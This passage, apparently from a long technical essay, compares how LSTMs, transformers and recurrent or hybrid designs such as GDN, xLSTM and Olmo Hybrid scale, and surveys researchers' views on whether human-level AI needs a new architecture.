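- The part due to unfinished training falls as training time to the power −1/3. As predictions become more confident, the softmax step at the output passes back a weaker training signal.
- The part due to limited width falls in proportion to 1/width. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.
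- The part due to limited depth falls in proportion to 1/depth. Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors average out.

The number of weights in a transformer is roughly proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, each grows as the cube root of the number of weights, so the loss falls as model size to the power −1/3. Under ordinary training, it also falls as the amount of data to the power −1/3. Dividing compute evenly between model size and data makes each grow as the square root of compute, so the loss falls as compute to the power −1/6. On this theory, the architecture and the kind of data change only the constant factors in these power laws.

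The theory fits three families of models well, including Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four of the Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to one third. But all three families are ordinary transformers, and the argument about depth concerns how transformer layers behave. The evidence therefore shows that minor variations on one design share a slope, but not what slope an LSTM would have. Liu and Gore call the idea a hypothesis, and they think classes of model with better exponents may exist.

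Their account suggests one way the LSTM extrapolation could be wrong. They think that early in training, while predictions are still vague, the slope is shallower and depends on the data. Gundlach's transformers had an exponent of 0.093, well below one sixth, so they may have been in that early phase. If the slopes for LSTMs and transformers both steepen later and end up the same, the gap between the two architectures would stop growing. Nobody has trained LSTMs at a scale that would test this.

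Other theorists give the data a larger role. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the exponent for limited data, with no free parameters, from how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. The predictions match results from two styles of transformer on two text datasets. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on progressively simpler imitations of language and found that the exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that exponents don't depend on data. But even if the text alone sets the exponent, the model must be able to use that text, so for an LSTM that ignores distant words, the relevant statistics are those of a shorter context.

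In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a design can change the slope. They used only transformers, divided the layers into opening, middle and closing groups, and made two main changes.

The first change, called a boundary operator, adds no weights and no significant arithmetic. It rescales the running list of numbers between the groups and adds the output of the opening group back in. In a standard transformer, the numbers in that list grow from layer to layer, so each later layer changes them by a smaller proportion. The rescaling lets later layers have their full effect again. The second change grows the model during training. The middle group starts with two copies, and between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the trained copies are duplicated to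 make four.

| Change to the transformer | Gain at 10<sup>18</sup> operations | Gain at 10<sup>20</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator with two separate middle groups | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four middle groups | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| More layers, without the operator | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |

Adding layers alone gave a fixed gain, as the usual view predicts, but the gains from the boundary operator and growth increased with compute. To test the trend, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model with 7.4 billion weights, using eight times more compute than any run in the fit. Its loss was slightly better than forecast. They put its advantage over an ordinary transformer at 1.8, although they extrapolated the ordinary transformer's result, and project an advantage of 2.7 at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They also say it matched a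 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, but the data and scoring differed, so that comparison is weak evidence about architecture.

They tuned their models much more thoroughly than anyone has tuned an LSTM, fitting the learning rate, the amount of data per weight and other settings separately for each design. When they gave the boundary-operator model the ordinary transformer's settings, its better slope disappeared. This helps explain why earlier studies saw no change in slope. It is also a reason to distrust the LSTM's poor slope, since nobody has worked out the LSTM's settings at scale.

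The two positions are fairly close. Judging from the gains in the table, the growing model's exponent is about 4 percent higher than the ordinary transformer's. The exponents that Liu and Gore obtained from four Pythia models differ from one another by more than that. An exponent can be nearly universal for most purposes even if small differences in it compound into a factor of 2.7.

The transformer's exponent was 18 percent higher than the LSTM's in speech and 39 percent higher in text. Over a hundredfold increase in the older design's compute, the advantage from growing the model during training rose by about a fifth, while Gundlach's curves imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would more than triple. The evidence therefore suggests that adjusting the transformer barely affects its slope, but that replacing the LSTM changed the slope considerably. The claim about the LSTM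 rests on far weaker experiments than the claim about the transformer. It also applies to the classic LSTM and not to recurrence in general, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

### What estimates of algorithmic progress measure

A slope that changes with the design also affects the best-known estimates of how fast training methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues collected results from hundreds of models published between 2012 and 2023. They added terms to Hoffmann's scaling law that let weights and data count for more in later years. They estimated that methods became about 2.8 times more efficient each year, or 22,000 times over the period.

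This approach assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, but the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the approach counts that growth as new invention, which was Byrnes's objection. Gundlach's reconstruction accounts for a factor of 3,360 with one very large change, one moderate one and a few small ones. The unexplained factor of about 6.5 could come from better data, untested improvements or an error in the slopes.

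The yearly figure is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 95 percent interval, after an update to the data, is 1.5 to 64 times a year. Parker Whitfill argues that laboratories with more compute probably also have better methods, so a model that treats everyone's methods as equal in a given year will misjudge the rate, perhaps by as much as ninefold. A co-author of the study, writing for Epoch AI, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

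Combining separately measured improvements doesn't solve the problem either. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer one at a time, the gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured difference at the same loss was a factor of 7.9. They compare testing changes this way to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and the test then exaggerates how much engines have improved.

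Better data may account for much of the remainder. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers took one openly published transformer recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different collections can't be compared. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the period and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so better recipes helped even without the newer data.

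Every recipe in the experiment was a transformer, and the first of them appeared after the move away from LSTMs was over, so the result doesn't show that architecture hardly matters. The 3.7 measures six years of adjustments to one architecture, which fits with the small, fixed gains that Gundlach's team found for the same kinds of change. The experiment didn't test how an LSTM would have scored on the same data. The models were also small, and the researchers suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

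They also think the main benefit of work on models may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, which bears on every multiple in this section. As models grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes impossibly slow, and much research on architecture has gone into reducing these problems. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10<sup>19</sup> operations misses this benefit, because the older recipe still works at that size. Even there, the researchers' version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one of the collections. The LSTM may have reached such a limit much earlier. The largest one that Jelassi and colleagues could get to train on their copying task had 40 million weights. Using a curve to estimate how much compute an LSTM would need at a thousand times that size means assuming that someone could train it.

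## Whether recurrent models can match transformers today

Nobody has trained a classic LSTM at the size of a modern language model, but several groups have trained redesigned recurrent networks with billions of weights. On average loss, these networks now match or beat comparable transformers. They still do worse when a prediction depends on finding a particular earlier item, so the best recent designs keep a few attention layers. Attention therefore seems hard to remove entirely, though a language model may need much less of it than a transformer has.

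### How a transformer continues a pattern

In-context learning is the best candidate for an ability that the transformer added, since researchers noticed it in language models around the time transformers replaced recurrent networks. Researchers also understand part of the mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

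This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text has mentioned "Tim Rice" and the model has just read "Tim" for the second time:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at every position looks one token back and adds what it finds to the numbers at that position. The numbers at "Rice" now include a record that "Tim" came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Tim" looks for positions with that record. It finds "Rice" and raises the probability that "Rice" comes next.

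The circuit works even when the pair never appeared in training, so it also works on random tokens. A model that has read "The cat sat on the mat" can repeat the same step to continue a second "The cat" with "sat on the mat". Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads matter for in-context learning in general, not only for literal copying, and that this is also true in large models.

One way to test this is to switch the heads off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on an artificial sequence task. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the models rely on induction heads for that task, but translating from three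 examples may need more than that. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) points out that the induction-head account leaves out the transformer's per-position layers.

A transformer still has to learn the induction head during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task with a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head appeared grew roughly with the square of the context length.

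An LSTM would instead have to keep every pair in its state. That is possible for a short list, so finding out whether LSTMs learn to do it takes an experiment.

### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising about 1,600 labels. In many sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy its label from there instead.

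The test used two characters that the network had never seen, with four examples of each and labels assigned at random. The network had to get the answer from the context, and a guess would be right half the time. Transformers learned to use the context only when their training data contained both enough repetition within sequences and many rare characters. LSTMs and plain recurrent networks with the same number of weights didn't learn to do so, even on the data that worked for transformers.

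A year later, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, got what looks like the opposite result. They trained thirteen designs, including an LSTM, a plain recurrent network, Mamba and two transformers, on three tasks whose details changed with every prompt. In one, the network read "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b" and had to answer 3, the number paired with b in that prompt. The others were to infer a linear formula from examples and to sort points into clusters. All thirteen learned at least the easier versions of all three tasks.

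The results differ because memorised answers were useless in Lee's tasks, so a network had to use the context, whereas Chan's networks could lower their loss by memorising or by using the context. Chan's experiment therefore measured which solution training favoured. Ordinary text is closer to Chan's set-up, because a model can memorise the capital of France but has to take the name of a minor character from the story itself. On this evidence, an LSTM can learn in context in principle, but training on natural data may not lead it to do so.

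That conclusion depends on Chan's LSTMs having had suitable settings, and Lee's results give some reason to doubt that they did. In Lee's experiments, the recurrent networks scored well only with a few lucky combinations of settings, and those scores were hard to repeat. The transformers and some newer designs did well more reliably. Lee also cites earlier work in which LSTMs did learn in context from artificial text.

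The transformers' performance fell sharply when they were given many more examples than the 31 used in training, while on the linear-formula task the LSTM and the GRU, its simpler relative, held up fairly well.

### How a recurrent network can train in parallel

An LSTM has to process tokens in order because its gates depend on its own previous output and it applies a nonlinear function to the result at every step. Linear recurrent models drop both features within a layer. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, and each token determines what to multiply it by and what to add.

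Suppose the first token halves the state and adds 1, and the second multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 2. If the state starts at *h*, the result is:

0.8 × (0.5*h* + 1) + 2 = 0.4*h* + 2.8

The two steps have become one step of the same form. A chip can merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on, without knowing the starting state. If there were a tanh between the steps, the merged step would have no such short formula. The drawback is that a layer can't change its update rule based on what its state already holds, although nonlinear functions between layers partly make up for this.

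Mamba's multipliers normally lie between 0 and 1, and the layer computes them from the current token. A full stop could push the multipliers towards 0 and clear the state, while a filler word could leave them near 1. The multipliers resemble an LSTM's forget gate, except that they don't depend on the layer's previous output.

Gated DeltaNet, or GDN, uses a table of numbers as its state and treats it as a small look-up memory. In the version that Merrill and colleagues used for Olmo Hybrid, the update and the output are:

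*S<sub>t</sub>* = *α<sub>t</sub>* *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> (*I* − 2*β<sub>t</sub>* *k<sub>t</sub>* *k<sub>t</sub>*<sup>T</sup>) + *v<sub>t</sub>* *k<sub>t</sub>*<sup>T</sup>

*y<sub>t</sub>* = *S<sub>t</sub>* *q<sub>t</sub>*

The query *q*, key *k* and value *v* come from the current token, as in attention. The term in brackets first changes the value already stored under that key (*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged). At *β* = 0.5 it erases the old value, and as *β* approaches 1 it reverses that value's sign. The last term of the first line then stores the new value under the key, and a later query that matches the key reads it back. The factor *α*, between 0 and 1, makes the whole memory fade.

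The reversal lets GDN follow the cup game. With *β* at 1 and a key of (1, −1)/√2, the bracket becomes a table that swaps two numbers. The original GDN has *β* in place of 2*β*, so it can erase but not reverse, and therefore can't make the swap.

Each GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid keeps its state in thirty tables of 192 by 96 numbers. This state is far larger than that of an LSTM of similar width, but it stays at about 1 megabyte however long the text is. Full attention in a model of the same size can need 512 megabytes per layer after 32,000 tokens. A key of 96 numbers has only 96 fully separate directions, so the values in a table begin to interfere once it holds more than 96 of them.

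### Recurrence with no attention at all

The largest study of a purely recurrent design is *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, from October 2025. The xLSTM it tested alternates linear cells, which have a table-shaped memory, with per-position layers like those in a transformer. The study compared 380 training runs of this design with 292 of a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, using 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

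At every level of compute in that range, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer, apparently because the same compute could train a larger xLSTM. When compute was divided well between model size and training data, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss, but the xLSTMs used less arithmetic to connect tokens. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as texts get longer, so the xLSTM's advantage grew with context length. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM also took 30 to 50 percent less time to produce its first token than a transformer of the same size.

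The five researchers behind the study include Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and others who developed xLSTM. They trained both designs with a recipe derived from xLSTM's, which may have suited the transformer less well, and the transformer design, Llama 2, dates from 2023. The result is still hard to dismiss because the study was large and covered a wide range. A bigger limitation is that it measured only loss. The phone-book test described earlier showed that a recurrent model can have a good average loss but poor recall.

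Released models show the same problem. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with 7 billion weights trained on about 6 trillion tokens. They used RULER, a standard set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. Falcon Mamba scored 68 out of 100 on texts of 4,000 tokens, 24 at 16,000 and 0 at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid, with about as many weights and training tokens, scored 93, 90 and 85 at the same lengths. The two models trained on different data, so the design may not explain all of this very large difference.

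### What Olmo Hybrid changed

Olmo 3 is an openly documented transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In three-quarters of its layers, each token can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. In the rest, it can attend to all earlier tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced the restricted layers with GDN and kept the others, which gives three recurrent layers for every full attention layer. The new model has 7.0 billion weights, compared with Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and they trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens. Early in training, it ran slightly faster than Olmo 3 on the same chips.

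In the first stage of training, Olmo Hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49 percent fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. At the end of that stage it was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but behind in writing code (17.1 against 19.6) and in general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). It overtook Olmo 3 in those two areas after a second stage of training on selected data. However, that stage used a different data mixture and larger batches, so the first stage is the cleaner comparison.

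The long-context results depend partly on how Merrill and colleagues extended each model to longer texts. YaRN rescales the position information. DroPE removes one common kind of position information, on the theory that recurrent layers already keep track of order.

| RULER score by text length | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 with YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
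| Olmo Hybrid with DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The paper highlights the hybrid's gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the gain is only 6.0 points when both models use the same extension method. The hybrid also did slightly worse on the shortest texts. Both models have the same proportion of full attention layers, so these results show that recurrence works better alongside full attention than short-range attention does, but not that it can replace full attention over long ranges.

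The hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 narrowed or reversed when Merrill and colleagues trained both models to follow instructions and solve problems. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU and Olmo 3 scored 74.9, but on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the hybrid scored 66.2 and Olmo 3 scored 69.6. In versions trained to answer without thinking at length first, and then tuned on preferred answers, the hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME and Olmo 3 scored 23.5. The training data had been prepared for Olmo 3, which may have put the hybrid at a disadvantage.

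The hybrid was also harder to run. Its scores dropped steeply unless Merrill and colleagues turned off a standard speed optimisation. They suspect tiny rounding differences accumulate as the model updates its state thousands of times. With the optimisation off, the hybrid produced text at roughly half to nine-tenths of Olmo 3's speed. Storing the state at higher precision seemed to solve much of the problem.

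### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues also proved that mixing the two kinds of layer lets a network do something neither kind can do alone. Their example is a task they call state-based recall. A computer program has a long list of zeros and ones, and five variables that each hold a position in the list. The program swaps the values of the variables many times, then looks up the entry at the position that variable *a* now holds.

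A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers, then use attention to fetch the entry. It can also fetch all five entries first and then swap them. Either order needs only one switch between layer types. A transformer that answers immediately can't follow arbitrarily many swaps, if the usual conjecture about circuits is right, and a recurrent network can't store an arbitrarily long list.

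The trained networks largely matched the proof's predictions. The hybrid's accuracy stayed almost perfect with up to 128 swaps and 128 list entries, while the transformer and the pure GDN network got worse as the task grew. A hybrid without the sign reversal fell to 57 percent on the hardest version, where guessing gets 50 percent.

Adding blank tokens gives the hybrid extra room to compute. It can then solve every problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, including working out whether a long nested formula of "and" and "or" is true. The proof uses David Barrington's 1986 result that any problem in this class can be rewritten as a series of rearrangements of five objects. Attention does the rewriting, and the recurrent layers carry out the rearrangements.

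Memory can be the limit even on tasks that a large enough transformer could solve. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as copying a token whose distance back is set by the most recent number in the text. In a hybrid model, a recurrent layer can easily remember that number, and attention can then look back by the right distance. A purely recurrent model needs a large state to hold everything it might have to copy. A pure transformer needs attention windows that reach back to the number, which may be very far away. Full attention removes the window limit but requires keeping the whole text in memory. In two of their experiments, hybrids matched or beat pure models with six times as many weights.

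### Whether the advantage grows with scale

A hybrid's ability to follow swaps doesn't by itself explain why it should predict web text better. Merrill and colleagues therefore ran a separate scaling study of transformers, pure GDN models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They used the same data and training settings for all three, and fitted the results to Hoffmann's formula:

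*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the floor. The fitted exponents didn't differ reliably between designs. When Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for every design, the constant *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a statistically clear difference. If we ignore the smaller differences in *A* and *E*, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)<sup>1/0.22</sup>, or about 1.8 times, as much data as the hybrid at every scale.

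The paper also projects a saving that grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion. This projection comes from the fit with free exponents, which is much less certain. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations, that fit gives the hybrid a loss 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher, so it is safer to assume that the saving is a fixed multiple that does not change with model size.

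Merrill and colleagues explain the measured factor of 1.8 by modeling language as many small tasks. To take invented numbers, if a design couldn't express a tenth of the tasks and needed ten times as many examples for each of those, then by their formula it would need about a third more data overall. To reach 1.8, the design would have to be unable to express about a fifth of the tasks, or about 4 percent if each needed a thousand times as many examples. Long chains of swaps seem too rare in web text to make up such a share, so some other advantage of recurrent layers probably contributes. Merrill and colleagues suggest that more stable training might be one.

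The study also tested how much attention a hybrid needs. These are average scores at about 1 billion weights for predicting the correct answers to mathematics, code and general questions, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Recurrent layer | No attention | 1 layer in 8 | 1 layer in 4 | 1 layer in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.674 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.718 | Not run | 0.698 | Not run |

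The ordinary transformer scored 0.682. GDN without attention scored slightly higher, and the best hybrid slightly higher still. The models had somewhat different numbers of weights, so the smallest differences mean little. The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the amount of attention, since Mamba-2 trailed the transformer even with a quarter of its layers replaced by attention.

### Which words each kind of layer predicts

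An average can hide where each design does well, as it did in the recall tests. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, June 2026) compares the losses of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid token by token on the same passages of prose, computer code and markup.

The hybrid did better on most kinds of words. Its lead was larger on content words such as nouns and verbs (0.038) than on function words such as "the" and "of" (0.024). The lead almost disappeared when the next token continued a long phrase that had appeared earlier, which is where an induction head helps. It was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. A closing bracket has to match one already in the text, so attention can find most of the information needed to predict it.

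Li and Merrill then wrote test passages with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the word that depended on it. In one test, the passage introduced a man and a woman with different roles, and later required "he" or "she" to refer to the person in one of those roles. The hybrid generally did better on this test, even though it is close to the sentence about Maria, which looked like a natural task for attention. The hybrid was also better at recalling which of two characters had a certain attribute. The transformer was better at closing brackets at every distance.

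The theorems about state tracking don't predict the result on pronouns, because the passage fixes each person's role once and has no later changes that a model must apply in order. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of who is who and what has happened. The comparison covers only one pair of large models.

They also compared three smaller models from the Olmo Hybrid project, each with about 1 billion weights. Late in training, the pure GDN model and the transformer had about the same average loss. The GDN model was better on content words that didn't repeat an earlier phrase, but on the last token of a repeated five-token phrase, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the transformer's or the hybrid's, so it gave the right token about 10 to 18 percent less probability. These differences roughly cancelled out in the average.

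### What developers release

Several developers have released hybrids, although they don't agree on the mixture. Merrill and colleagues describe these designs:

| Model | Recurrent part | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion weights | Mamba-2 | 8% of layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion weights, 3 billion active per token | Mamba-2 | 15% of layers |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion weights, 3 billion active per token | Kimi DeltaNet | 25% of layers |
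| Falcon H1, 7 billion weights | Mamba-2 | Beside the recurrent part in every layer |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 also combine GDN with attention. Like Kimi Linear, they use versions without the sign reversal, the feature that matters most for following swaps. The developers of these models evidently had other reasons to use recurrent layers, and an obvious one is lower memory use on long texts.

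Pure transformers remain competitive. Qwen 3, a transformer with 8 billion weights, scored 67.2 in mathematics against Olmo Hybrid's 55.1, and 90.1 against 86.4 on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Qwen 3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid architecture's advantage is equivalent to less than twice the data, so it can't make up for that difference. Developers also have to weigh the gain against the work of adapting software and training recipes, which Merrill and colleagues found difficult even with an openly documented model. They say there is still no consensus that the switch is worth its cost and risk.

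These newer designs help show whether recurrent networks lost to transformers only because they were a poor fit for graphics chips. GDN trains efficiently on those chips but still lags behind transformers on repeated phrases. Poor hardware fit can't explain that gap, which probably comes from the fixed size of GDN's state.

On the obstacle view, a repaired recurrent network should close most of its gap with the transformer. Repaired networks have done this on average loss without any attention. However, the repair that has worked at scale so far for recall is to put some attention back, which supports the view that attention added an ability. The repaired networks also use much of the transformer's design, including its queries, keys and values and its per-position layers, so their success doesn't show that the 1997 LSTM would have performed as well with more compute.

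## Whether human-level systems need another architectural advance

People often treat three separate claims about future architectures as one: that a design much better than the transformer exists, that human-level AI needs one, and that somebody will find one soon. A better design might exist but only make AI cheaper, or human-level AI might need a design that nobody finds for thirty years. Altman is betting only on the first claim, that researchers can still find a design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

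The LSTM's history gives that bet some support, because one design change brought a gain that seems to grow with scale. Whether human-level AI *needs* another such change depends on what today's systems can't do and whether their architecture is the reason.

A system can also fall short because of its training method, its objective, its data or the software around it. When Patel asked in 2023 whether models would need bodies, Amodei said he thought of embodiment less as a new architecture than as a change in the loss function and the data. The same network could learn from a robot's camera or from books.

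"Human-level" has no agreed meaning either. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis uses for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Amodei prefers "country of geniuses in a data center", by which he means AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces as people.

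### What the heads of the large developers expect

Amodei thinks new inventions are possible but probably not required. In 2023 he expected them to speed up progress only a little. In February 2026 he told Patel that training on text, reinforcement learning and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses", although there could be gaps. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90 percent, and had a hunch, which he put at closer to 50/50, that it would take one to three years. His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, which is a problem with the training signal more than with the design of the network.

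Altman made his bet in a talk to Stanford students in February 2026, when asked which area of AI research was undervalued. In the same talk, covered in The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he said that second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI, which means by about 2028. Marcus reads the bet as conceding that AGI needs a new architecture, and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI. But Altman didn't make AGI conditional on the new design. He suggested that today's models could help find it, and someone who thinks AGI is two years away may well expect the better design to come afterwards. The Independent reported that in December 2025 he named "infinite, perfect memory" as the next big breakthrough. Such memory could come from a new architecture or from better software around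 the present one.

Marcus also says that Hassabis is "no longer on board" with pure scaling. Even if so, Hassabis now expects human-level AI sooner than he did before. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces his forecasts from five to ten years in December 2025 to around 2030 in May 2026. In an October 2026 profile, which appeared in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he gave two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, so he evidently thinks that something is missing and that researchers will supply it soon.

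*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), also by a DeepMind researcher, lists "technological paradigm shifts" as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself. On this account, human-level AI can arrive before a new paradigm does.

### Researchers who think something is missing

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." The newsletter Transformer quotes him in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which points out that some sceptics blame the structure of language models and others blame how developers train them. "Research" covers work on both, so he isn't necessarily predicting a successor to the transformer.

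Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said before he left the company in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He proposes a design called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. Given a video, a JEPA system predicts a compressed description of the next moment instead of every pixel. If the video shows a ball rolling across a carpet, the description can include the ball and leave out the carpet's fibres, which a pixel-predicting model would also have to predict. LeCun would pair JEPA with a second system that acts and learns from the results. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the approach to planning in general.

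Much of LeCun's proposal concerns what the system predicts and where its experience comes from, even though its name includes "architecture". A network built from transformer layers could train on the same objective, so transformers could remain in use even if LeCun is right that predicting text is not enough.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles now widely used to test AI, has also long doubted that scaling language models would be enough. He judges intelligence by how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill, so he gives less weight to a high score that took enormous amounts of training. Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and has argued since at least 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI without new architectures.

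At OpenAI, Jerry Tworek believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last advance needed for AGI, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He later changed his mind. The Chinese report *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026) describes how test scores kept rising, but the improvement did not carry over fully to the vaguer problems that customers brought. Tworek and Rohan Anil, who had helped lead the training of Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation to look for a new architecture, though they don't think it has to discard the transformer.

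Financial interests may bias the forecasts on both sides. Large developers raise money on the promise that present methods are close to success, while LeCun's and Tworek's companies depend on investors who think those methods will fall short.

### Learning after deployment

A language model's weights normally stop changing before customers use it. When users run into a new kind of failure, engineers collect examples, add them to the training data and release another version. Tworek complains that the laboratory, rather than the model, learns from these failures.

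Developers have two partial remedies, in-context learning and fine-tuning. In-context learning works immediately, but the model loses what it has learned when the session ends or the software trims old text to make room. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, so its effects last, but it usually takes many examples and can damage older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model fine-tuned on a company's invoices might get worse at writing code. Tworek wants to build a rule for learning into the architecture. The rule would determine what the system keeps from each new experience, how it connects that with what it has already learned, and when it changes its behaviour.

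Amodei thinks AI can do a great deal without continual learning. He told Patel that engineers who use Claude to write software rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the whole codebase into its context. Patel replied that software is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is written down. He gave the example of a video editor, who spends months learning what the audience likes. Amodei thought a future system could learn much of that by studying old episodes, past edits and listeners' comments, and by asking questions. He also said developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

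It isn't clear that the gap is architectural. Nothing in a transformer's design stops gradient descent from continuing after release. Researchers lack a simple and reliable way to teach a released model from a few examples without harming its older skills, and a better training method might be enough. But an architecture can also include a learning rule. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid, described earlier, already update a small look-up memory as they read each token. That memory is temporary, but a larger, lasting version would be close to what Tworek describes.

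### Learning from few examples

Amodei estimates that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while language models train on trillions. Using 300 million words for the person and Olmo Hybrid's six trillion tokens for the model, the ratio is about 20,000 to one. In 2023 he called this gap "one of the remaining mysteries". Models at the time were also two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the brain, counting a weight as a synapse, so their size may have been part of the reason. He also wondered whether images explain some of the gap, because people take in far more data through their eyes than through words.

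By 2026 Amodei had another explanation. Evolution has shaped the brain's structure before birth, while a language model starts with random weights, so training on text may replace part of evolution as well as part of childhood learning. Once trained, models learn quickly from examples in their context. Patel asked why, in that case, developers spend so much on practice environments that teach models to use particular office programs. Amodei answered that the aim is general skill, as it was with training on text. He recalled that when he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression that had not appeared in that form in its training data.

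Architecture could plausibly help here, because a design's built-in assumptions affect what it learns from limited data, but the improvements measured so far are tiny compared with the gap. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the Olmo hybrid to reach the same loss. Even if every new design saved that much and the savings multiplied, it would take about 17 new designs to close the 20,000-fold gap.

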